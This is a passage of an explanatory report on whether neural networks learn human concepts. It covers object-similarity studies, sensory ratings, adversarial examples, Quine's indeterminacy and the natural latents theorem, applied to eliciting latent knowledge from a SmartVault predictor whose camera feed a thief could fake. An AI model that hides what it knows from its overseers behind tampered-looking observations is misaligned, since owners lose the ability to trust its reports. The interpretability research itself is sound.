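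The scores don't show what drives the choices, so researchers also fit *dimensions* to the choices. A program gives every object a list of weights, none negative and most zero, and adjusts them until they predict which objects people keep together. Suppose the only dimensions are "food" and "red", and a tomato gets weights of 2 and 1, milk gets 2 and 0, and a fire engine gets 0 and 1. For each pair, the program multiplies the two objects' weights on each dimension and adds the products. The total is 4 for the tomato and milk, 1 for the tomato and fire engine, and 0 for the milk and fire engine. The program then raises *e* to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives a probability of about 94 percent that the fire engine is the odd one out. Swapping each object's food and red weights makes the milk the odd one out with the same probability.

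Two people who give different weights to the same features sometimes still make the same choice. Asked to pick the odd one out from a tomato, a strawberry and a table, someone who goes by food and someone who goes by colour will both pick the table.

### What drives the choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues gave two commercial models 4.7 million triplets that 12,340 people had already judged. ChatGPT-3.5, which handled only text, got a short definition of each object. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which is *multimodal*, meaning it takes images as well as text, got the photographs. Du and colleagues then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, to match the number that earlier work had found in people's choices.

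Most of the models' dimensions were easy to label, and many resembled human ones, such as "animal-related", "food-related" and "electronics". Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no such relation.) Du and colleagues also report that people and both models share 38 dimensions, but they counted any correlation above 0.2 as sharing. That threshold is generous, because at 0.2 one set of weights accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in the other.

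People had dimensions that the models lacked, for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things. The models made finer distinctions among kinds of things, separating vegetables from fruit and livestock from wild animals. Gemini also merged the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one for insects. Some of these differences come from the set-up. ChatGPT worked from definitions, and a definition of "car" doesn't mention the colour of the car in the photograph. It agreed with people more when it got descriptions of the particular images. But Gemini got the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

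In the study, the dimensions fitted to Gemini's choices predicted 63.4 percent of Gemini's choices, and the dimensions fitted to people's choices predicted 64.1 percent of people's choices. Neither figure measures how much Gemini and people agree.

A model trained on human writing may also answer as people would without relying on the same distinctions internally. Du and colleagues have some evidence on this from Qwen2-VL, a smaller model whose internal activity they could record. The similarities implied by its stated choices correlated with human ones at 0.70, but the similarities in its activity correlated at only 0.42. The comparison is imperfect because they recorded only the part of the model that processes images. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the two correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025)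 reports a result that imitation in the final answer can't explain. The internal representations of a larger Llama model, trained only on text, could predict choices that people had made from photographs, although less well than the ceiling allows.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied the internal activity of VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier that psychologists often use as a model of human vision. They used this activity to simulate 20 million choices on 24,102 images of the THINGS objects, and fitted 70 dimensions to the simulated choices and 68 to the human ones. The overall correlation between the network's similarities and people's was 0.55.

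Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, sorted them into visual ones (such as "round" or "green") and semantic ones (such as "food"). Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while the network relied far more on visual or mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Du and colleagues found nearly the reverse in chatbots, whose choices depended more on what kind of thing an object was, and less on its appearance, than people's did. The mismatch therefore differs between networks, and its direction seems to depend on what a network learned from and on whether researchers measure its activity or its stated answers.

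Mahner and colleagues then tested whether the network's dimensions were labelled accurately. They mapped which parts of an image raised a dimension's value, generated new images that raised it as far as possible, and edited images, for example by turning a white toilet black. All three checks mostly supported the labels. But when they compared the network's "animal" dimension with people's, image by image, some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages, wire mesh and other non-animals scored high. The network's dimension for string-like things also covered objects that weren't string-like. Checking only the highest-scoring images would have suggested that the concepts matched.

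They also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network picked the same object based on different dimensions, as with the tomato, the strawberry and the table.

Newer work suggests that training can narrow the gap. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained a multimodal model towards the 66 human dimensions. The model agreed more with human similarity judgments, stayed competitive on standard tests, and moved closer to patterns in an independent set of brain scans. The last result is the most interesting, because the model hadn't simply learned to copy the scans. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that matching human similarity judgments helps a model retrieve images but may make it worse at classifying them.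 Models' tendency to rely on texture more than people do, known since 2018, still appears as a standard finding in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026).

All of these comparisons have two limits. A single overall score hides a lot, and *TopoAlign* (2026) cites several reviews that found no similarity measure that captures everything. More importantly, the people who built THINGS chose objects that have names and that anyone can easily pick out in a photograph. If a network also groups things in a way that people have no word for, a test that uses objects like tomatoes and tables is unlikely to reveal it.

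### Words for what the body does

People and models share at least one kind of input, photographs, but a chatbot's training covers smelling a flower or kicking a ball only through what people have written about it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a thing is. Six covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five covered movement, such as how much people experience "flower" through actions of the torso.

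For each scale, Xu and colleagues measured how well one person's ratings matched another's and how well a model's ratings matched a person's. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse than another person.

| Kind of scale | Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
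| Movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On nine of the 18 scales, GPT-4's ratings matched people's ratings better than people's ratings matched each other. This is less impressive than it sounds because individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives something close to the average will match most people better than another person does.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 on scales more closely related to vision, and this relation explained about 70 percent of the differences in improvement between scales. It explained only 26 percent for Gemini's improvement on PaLM. Images probably helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues present this analysis only as a pilot.

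Xu and colleagues' sample instruction asks how arousing "human beings think each word is", so a model could answer well by imitating people. The successes are therefore weak evidence about how the model itself classifies things. The failures are stronger evidence, because most of the models couldn't even imitate people well on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because people seldom write about what their muscles do, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

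The models in that study are now old, but the gap hasn't closed. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes experiments that asked 21 models, including recent frontier ones, for the properties of abstract concepts. People associate such concepts with bodily sensations, feelings and social situations, and the models' answers differed from theirs by a large and consistent margin. However, the researchers did find features related to these properties inside Google's Gemma models, so a model's activity may contain more of this information than its answers show.

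People and models may still be able to communicate about flowers. As Xu and colleagues point out, people born blind have colour concepts much like those of sighted people, and they acquired them largely from language. But a person and a model can't both feel a kick, so someone who wants to check what the model's internal pattern for "kick" stands for has to rely on videos and descriptions.

### Patterns that people do not perceive

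The most direct test is to change an input and compare how people and models respond. In one case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People saw no difference, but an image classifier labeled the altered photograph a gibbon. Such inputs are called *adversarial examples*, and at first they seemed to be mere malfunctions.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. They called these patterns *non-robust features* because tiny changes to an image can destroy or reverse them. ("Feature" here means a pattern in the images, but elsewhere in this report it means a pattern in a network's activity.) They imperceptibly altered each photograph in a collection until a network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then filed it under that label. A photograph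 of a dog, for example, might be filed under "cat". To a person, the pictures simply look mislabeled. They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network did well. People could see nothing in the altered pictures that matched the label "cat", so the network must have learned the imperceptible pattern, and that pattern must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust patterns from a training set. Networks trained on the remaining data were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images, because the removed patterns had carried useful information. The theory also explains why one altered image often fools several networks with different designs, since they could all have learned the same pattern.

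Later researchers have limited the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes it in its title. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network and correspond to nothing in the data. Only the first kind has a meaning to translate, because it uses something in the world that the network detects and people don't.

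People may notice some of these patterns too. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses experiments on two kinds of adversarial image in which people guessed the machine's label well above chance. He also asks whether we would use such patterns in our own categories if we could recognize them. If we would, then they are undiscovered properties of cats, as atomic number once was of gold. If we wouldn't, then the network and the person are classifying for different purposes, and they would still classify differently even if the person could see the patterns.

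### Whether networks have learned human concepts

Freiesleben uses these findings to question a common view that networks do human tasks well, must therefore have learned human concepts, and store those concepts in individual units. He accepts that networks do many human tasks well, but objects that researchers rarely say what would count as evidence for the other two claims. He proposes that a part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it takes away the network's ability to use the concept. A unit for addition, for example, should be active whenever the network adds, and the network should be unable to add without it.

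He thinks the evidence that networks learn human concepts is mixed. One point in favour is that engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which wouldn't work if the network had learned only accidents of its training set. Researchers can also train a probe to detect, say, red in images, push the network's activity along the direction the probe finds, and see whether the answers change. Such tests have shown that one classifier used red to recognize fire engines and another used gender to recognize aprons. But the examples define the concept the probe looks for. If every basketball in them is orange and nothing else is, the direction found for "basketball" might stand for "orange". The method also can't find concepts that people lack, because someone has to supply the examples.

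Freiesleben cites adversarial examples as evidence against this story because he thinks they reveal more than an unusual reliance on texture. A panda's shape should outweigh any amount of gibbon-like texture, so a classifier that labels a panda a gibbon because of its texture hasn't learned which features matter more. He also speculates, without offering a count, that there are probably many more concepts useful for prediction that people don't use than ones they do.

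He is most sceptical about single units. One method generates images that activate a unit most strongly. For one well-known unit, it produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies, depending on how the search began. Another method, *network dissection*, checks whether a unit responds to the same part of an image that people have marked as, say, "airplane". The best examples overlapped by only 30 percent, and the researchers counted any overlap of 4 percent or more as a match. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". When the same researchers later removed units that matched a class, performance on that class fell by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case.

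These are good reasons to doubt that a unit is a concept, but weaker reasons to doubt that the network has the concept. A network with a distributed representation of airplanes might still recognize them after losing 37 units. Freiesleben allows for this, and researchers could detect such a representation with his second condition by removing the whole pattern. Most of his evidence comes from image classifiers, and he expects models that generate images or text to have richer concepts, since producing a thing takes more knowledge than labeling it.

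### What remains of pointing

People and networks can point at the same ordinary objects in ordinary scenes. A current model asked which of three pictures shows a tomato will nearly always pick the one a person would. For particular objects, the shared world helps people and models agree on what they are pointing at, roughly as the sky did for astronomers. But an astronomer who agreed on which object was Mars couldn't turn out to have meant "Mars, or any wire mesh", whereas the "animal" dimension that Mahner and colleagues studied included wire mesh as well as animals. So agreement over even thousands of examples doesn't guarantee that a network's internal pattern has the same boundaries as the human word.

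Sharing the data gives people a way to check what a model's patterns stand for. If researchers find an activity pattern in the SmartVault's predictor that appears whenever the diamond is on its pedestal, they can replace the diamond with glass, keep the diamond but change the lighting, or leave only its reflection in the case. If the pattern follows the diamond every time, they have much better evidence that it stands for the diamond. Researchers can even run such tests on image patterns that nobody can see, as Ilyas and colleagues did by adding and removing them by computer. Astronomers similarly accepted moons of Jupiter that no one had seen without a telescope.

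The check requires somebody to know what is really in the scene. When the object is glass or a reflection, the researchers know because they arranged it. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and nobody noticed, people would point at the picture and call it the diamond.

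## When agreement about observations guarantees a translation

Suppose that a person and a model gave the same probability to every recording that any camera or thermometer could make. We might expect them to describe the world in the same terms, or in terms that convert into each other.

W. V. Quine argued that agreement about observations need not settle how to translate a language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "rabbit parts that are still attached to each other" or "a short stretch of a rabbit's life", since anybody who points at a rabbit also points at those. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but would first have to decide which of the speakers' words means "the same", and a different decision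 would support a different meaning of "gavagai". Quine called this the *indeterminacy of translation*.

Wentworth and Lorell cite Quine for a worry from his 1975 paper on scientific theories that have the same observable consequences but posit different things. Some of these differences are trivial. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book contradicts the old one, but a reader who swaps the words back recovers the original. Quine was interested in pairs of theories that no such reinterpretation would reconcile.

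Neural network researchers face the same difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation of a network *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. Matching the network's outputs therefore doesn't establish that an explanation is explanatorily faithful.

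### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation must exist despite all this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a probabilistic model of the same surroundings, M_A and M_B. X stands for observations that both can make, and they give every possible value x of X the same probability:

P[X = x | M_A] = P[X = x | M_B]

Alice and Bob also agree on how to divide X into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as an instrument's morning and afternoon readings. Otherwise their models may differ completely. Alice explains X with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains it with Λ_B.

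Alice wants a guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, meaning that the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers. She doesn't know Bob's model, so the guarantee must hold whatever latent he uses. In the SmartVault, Alice would be the owner and Bob the predictor, and the direct translator would have to compute this function.

Both latents must satisfy *mediation*, which means that they explain all the dependence between the two parts of the data:

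P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two sets of rolls of a loaded die, the first set helps predict the second only because it reveals how the die is loaded, which is Λ.

The other condition is *redundancy*, which requires that each part of the data is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

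Here f₁ and f₂ are fixed rules for calculating Λ, one from each part. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which we can tell from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. In practice redundancy is usually approximate, so they measure how far it is from exact by the *entropy* H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after we have seen X₁. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

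A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

A natural latent is enough because, given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But redundancy means that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Alice's latent, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, just as two separate coin flips can match every time only if each coin has the same face on both sides. So Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which makes hers a function of his.

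Alice's guarantee depends on the redundancy condition, which requires her latent to be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to cover this case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ alone.

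The guarantee runs in one direction. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's doesn't, and she isn't guaranteed to understand it. This is the kind of guarantee ELK needs, because the owner wants an answer about the diamond, not a full account of the predictor's physics. If both latents are natural, however, each is a function of the other.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens gradually. Given Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

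### Temperature, coins and unreliable sensors

Temperature is a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be complete descriptions of two small regions some distance apart, including the position and speed of every atom. We can work out the temperature from either region alone. A cube of argon a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 25 million atoms at room temperature and pressure, and their average kinetic energy typically gives the temperature to within 0.05 degrees. Temperature also satisfies mediation, at least approximately, because collisions scramble the atoms' motion so thoroughly that, once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other.

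An observer who had never heard of temperature might describe the gas in a way we would find bizarre. If that description gave the right probabilities and explained the dependence between the regions, we could still in principle calculate the temperature from it. The argument requires equilibrium, because if someone heats one end of the container, the two regions have different temperatures and we can't calculate a single temperature from both.

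Wentworth and Lorell calculate the size of the errors for a biased coin. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since the flips are independent once we know it. The majority result is only approximately redundant, because the two batches can disagree if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell find that someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The uncertainty is close to one bit for those biases, which are 6 percent of the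 possible values, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The mediation error is zero, so the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority. A more careful version of the proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. Without any information the uncertainty would be one bit, so the translation from "bias" to "majority" is nearly perfect. The majority doesn't translate back into the bias, since we would expect a majority of heads from a bias of either 0.6 or 0.9. The majority also fails mediation, so it isn't a natural latent.

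The error bound gets worse as we divide the data into more parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations. A single roll gives very little information about how the die is loaded, but 500 rolls give a lot.

Redundancy fails badly when each part of the data gives only partial evidence about the latent. Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be on its pedestal or not, and two sensors each report "yes" or "no" with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors. Alice's latent is whether the diamond is there. It satisfies mediation exactly, but someone who sees only one sensor's report still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

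Bob's model has no diamond. In it, the first sensor shows "yes" half the time, and the second sensor matches the first 82 percent of the time. Alice's model gives the same predictions, because in hers the sensors match when both are right (81 percent of the time) or both are wrong (1 percent).

| First sensor | Second sensor | Alice's model | Bob's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 41% | 41% |
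| yes | no | 9% | 9% |
| no | yes | 9% | 9% |
| no | no | 41% | 41% |

No number of readings from these two sensors could show that one model is better than the other. Bob's latent is the first sensor's reading, which explains all the dependence between the two sensors. The best translation is "the diamond is there if the first sensor shows 'yes'", which is wrong one time in ten. The theorem limits the remaining uncertainty to 2 × 0.47, or 0.94 bits out of a possible one, so it guarantees almost nothing here.

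More sensors would solve this problem, provided they make their mistakes independently. With 25 in each group, a majority vote of either group would be wrong less than one time in a million, so any model that predicted all 50 readings and explained the dependence between the groups would have to determine whether the diamond is there. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of 50 cameras, all 50 are wrong together. We can then work out from either group whether the cameras face something that looks like a diamond, and that is the natural latent.

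### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The theorem assumes equal predictions, but people usually want the information in a model because it predicts better than they do. If the SmartVault's video looked perfect, its owner would expect anyone who reached for the diamond to be able to pick it up. A version of the predictor that also predicted touch would instead predict that the person's hand would touch paper. So their predictions differ in exactly the scenes where the owner needs help.

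The guarantee also assumes that both sides divide the data in the same way, and a concept can be natural for one division but not another. Temperature is natural for two regions that each contain millions of atoms, but not for two single atoms, because the speed of one atom gives only a very rough idea of the temperature.

Finally, each side's latent has to explain all the dependence between the parts. A network's whole internal state can meet this condition. If a network reads the first half of a video and predicts the second half from its state alone, the first half can affect the prediction only through that state. But a single feature inside the network usually explains only some of the dependence. The theorem therefore implies that a person's natural latent is a function of the network's whole state, which may contain billions of numbers, but it doesn't show which part of that state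 matters.

Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a function exists. The function may be impossible to find or too long to write down, depending on how many concepts a model has and how it stores them. Natural latents also need not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that, in the exact case, they exist only if some quantity has the same value in both parts of the data and the parts are otherwise independent. The two cheap sensors share no such quantity, because every combination of readings can occur.

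The redundancy condition creates another difficulty for ELK. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from X₁ without using Bob's model. The theorem guarantees a translation only for concepts whose values can be calculated from more than one part of the data. This can still be useful, because the calculation may be too hard for a person to do by inspection, such as working out a temperature from 25 million speeds, and the model may already have done it. But if a tampered video looks exactly like an honest one, no calculation on the video alone can reveal whether the diamond is there. The theorem gives the owner no guarantee in that case, even though the predictor may have the information from the actions that led to the theft.

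### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary orbits are a good test because astronomers have described the same motions with two sets of variables. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton described the force on the planet at each moment, from which the ellipse follows. For a single planet and a sun of known mass, we can convert either description into the other. We can calculate the force from the ellipse and the planet's position on it, and the ellipse from the planet's position and velocity.

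Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which variables a network would learn. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 small intervals and gave every interval its own symbol. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, to predict the next symbol. It had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 20 billion symbols.

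The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little more training on new tasks, to see how it would extend what it had learned. In one test they made 100 small data sets in which the right answers depended only on masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit in Newton's theory. The network often gave similar answers for systems in which these quantities were very different, and different answers for systems in which they were similar.

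In another test, the researchers trained the model to predict the strength of the force on a planet, then used a program that searches for formulas to find a law that fitted its predictions. They did this with five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of which was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law all five times.

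The test seems fair because Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values from each test orbit. Nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star. Once the two values are known, only the distance still varies. A separate experiment with two bodies of more similar mass also failed to produce Newton's law.

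These results are consistent with the theorem. The network predicted orbits very well, so the information that determines them must have been in its internal state. The experiments tested whether the network could use that information for a new task after a few examples, and it couldn't. A translation can exist but be hard to find, even with the training procedure that produced the network.

Vafa and colleagues saw something similar with the board game Othello. After training on lists of moves, their networks nearly always suggested legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but with the same legal moves as the real board. The network had kept what it needed to choose a legal move and lost other details. A predictor trained only on video might also keep what it needs to predict the video, and have a muddled version of other things people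 want to know.

A small test on three chatbots from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. The chatbots received ten force values for each of five solar systems and had to fill in the rest. They weren't told that the numbers were forces, and newer models have replaced all three, so the test is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to the symbols. Each interval's symbol starts out as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from scratch that neighbouring intervals are close together in space. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the symbols in Vafa and colleagues' trained network with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating a force that depends on the square of a distance.

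Liu and colleagues trained smaller transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet and a star of fixed mass. They gave the networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions a network could see, and used probes to look for the quantities in Kepler's and Newton's descriptions.

| Past positions visible | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
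|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given a long stretch of the orbit learned the ellipse, and one given only two positions learned the force. Both learned from the same kind of orbits, and a translation between the two descriptions exists. This is a small case of Quine's point, though the networks' predictions weren't quite equal. The network given the longer stretch made smaller errors, so a researcher choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the one with Kepler's variables.

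The probes were linear, so they could only compute weighted sums of the network's internal numbers. An R² of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the other quantity, because a more complicated calculation might recover it exactly. As Liu and colleagues point out, they also had to know what to look for. They knew about ellipses and forces because Kepler and Newton had already found them.

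The difference between the two networks could matter more in new situations. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's variables would do better on motions unlike those in its training, although they did not show this. If a heavy object passed near the planet, we could add its force to the star's and continue the calculation, but the old ellipse would no longer describe the orbit. A translation from the ellipse to the force would also stop working, because it depends on the planet following that ellipse.

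### Do old concepts survive as limiting cases?

Optimists often point out that Newton's mechanics survives within Einstein's as the limiting case of low speeds and weak gravity. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect this kind of survival. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the new theory explains all the dependence between them, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's variables. They suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether their concepts are likely to outlast their theories.

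The mass of the sun passes this check. In Newton's theory, we can calculate it from any planet's orbit by cubing the planet's average distance from the sun and dividing by the square of the time the orbit takes. If we measure distance and time relative to the earth's orbit, the earth gives exactly 1, Mars gives 1.000 and Jupiter gives 1.001. The planets hardly affect each other, so the sun's mass also explains nearly all the dependence between their orbits that isn't due to chance in how the planets formed. General relativity also includes the sun's mass and gives nearly the same value for it.

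In Ptolemy's astronomy, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each travel around a small circle whose centre travels around the earth. For all three, the line from the centre of the small circle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the earth to the sun's average position, so we can work out the same direction from the motion of any of them. Ptolemy's system offered no reason for this. The shared direction survived the Copernican revolution, but Copernicus explained it by the earth's own motion around the sun.

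Other concepts survived in a much weaker sense. We can use general relativity to calculate what Newton would have called the force of gravity on a planet, but in Einstein's theory no such force acts on a freely falling planet. The number is still a useful approximation, but it no longer explains anything. This fits Kuhn's view that statements about particular cases carry over more easily than laws do. The approximation is measurably off for Mercury, whose elliptical orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

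Physicists can recover familiar concepts from Einstein's equations by making speeds small, but nobody knows of a quantity in a trained network that we could reduce to the same effect. For a learned model, the lesson therefore has to rest on the theorem, which requires that the model agree with us about the situations in question and that several parts of the data reveal the concept. The lesson offers little reassurance about situations in which the model predicts well and we don't, which are the ones ELK was meant to handle.

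### Does one world force one set of concepts?

A stronger form of optimism is that any sufficiently capable learner will end up with the same concepts, because there is only one world to learn about. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued for something like this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), claiming that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as evidence of convergence.

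The main comparison used pictures with captions. A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language network does the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures with the most similar lists. They did the same for its caption, then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language networks, even though none had been trained on pictures.

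Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have no real similarity. Larger networks produce longer lists of numbers for each input, and measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs produce higher scores for longer lists, even random ones. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, which improves by chance as they compare more pairs.

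To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They did this many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language networks on 1,024 captioned pictures.

Before the correction, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a standard measure of overall arrangement, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language networks' ability. After it, the correlation was 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which inputs were close to each other, but not about how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, and called it *Aristotelian*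 after Plato's student.

Later work disputes both the correction and the neighbourhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, so larger models seemed to move away from the vision networks. When they compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall arrangement remains an open question.

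In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between neighbours collapses in larger collections of inputs. Shi and colleagues discuss this result and think it is at least partly because adding inputs makes the test harder. The ten nearest neighbours among a million pictures are much more alike than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the networks have to agree on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the overlap stays nearly stable.

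*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports agreement in a larger structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88 percent of the links shared by the vision and language networks they studied join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the evidence from neighbourhoods.

There is good evidence that better networks agree more about which things are roughly alike, but no settled evidence that they agree about more than that. Agreement about neighbours is neither sufficient nor necessary for a translation. Two networks can both put dogs near other dogs but disagree about where dogs end and wolves begin. A translation can also exist between networks that disagree about neighbours, because the function in the theorem may rearrange the inputs in any way.

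*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. A more modest reading of the hypothesis is that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Even on that reading, similarity scores may partly reflect chance correlations, and they don't establish what any particular pattern stands for. For example, the network dimension for "animal" also covered wire mesh. The networks in these comparisons also learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so they might agree because people had already chosen what to photograph and how to describe it.

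The history of astronomy supports the lesson only in part. Babylonian and Chinese astronomers both identified the five naked-eye planets, because records from many nights reveal the same moving lights. They mostly drew different constellations, because the stars in a constellation have little in common except how they look from the earth, and nothing about the sky favours one way of joining them. A learned model is likely to have some version of any concept that many separate parts of its data reveal. It may not share our groupings that are more like constellations, since an observer who used different constellations could predict the sky just as well.

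## Whether a model's concepts can be put into words

Kuhn's remedy for incommensurability was to learn the other side's language instead of trying to translate it. Similarly, someone who grew up with the Greek constellations can learn the Chinese ones in a few evenings from a star chart or a friend who knows them. But the remedy requires people who speak the language, or at least something they wrote, such as Aristotle's treatises. With a neural network, we may have only its outputs, and those may not be in any language.

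How serious this problem is depends on the network. Unlike a chess program, which produces moves, a chatbot produces English and has learned from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. But it may not use words the way people do, and much of what happens inside it never appears in its output.

### Learning chess concepts from a machine

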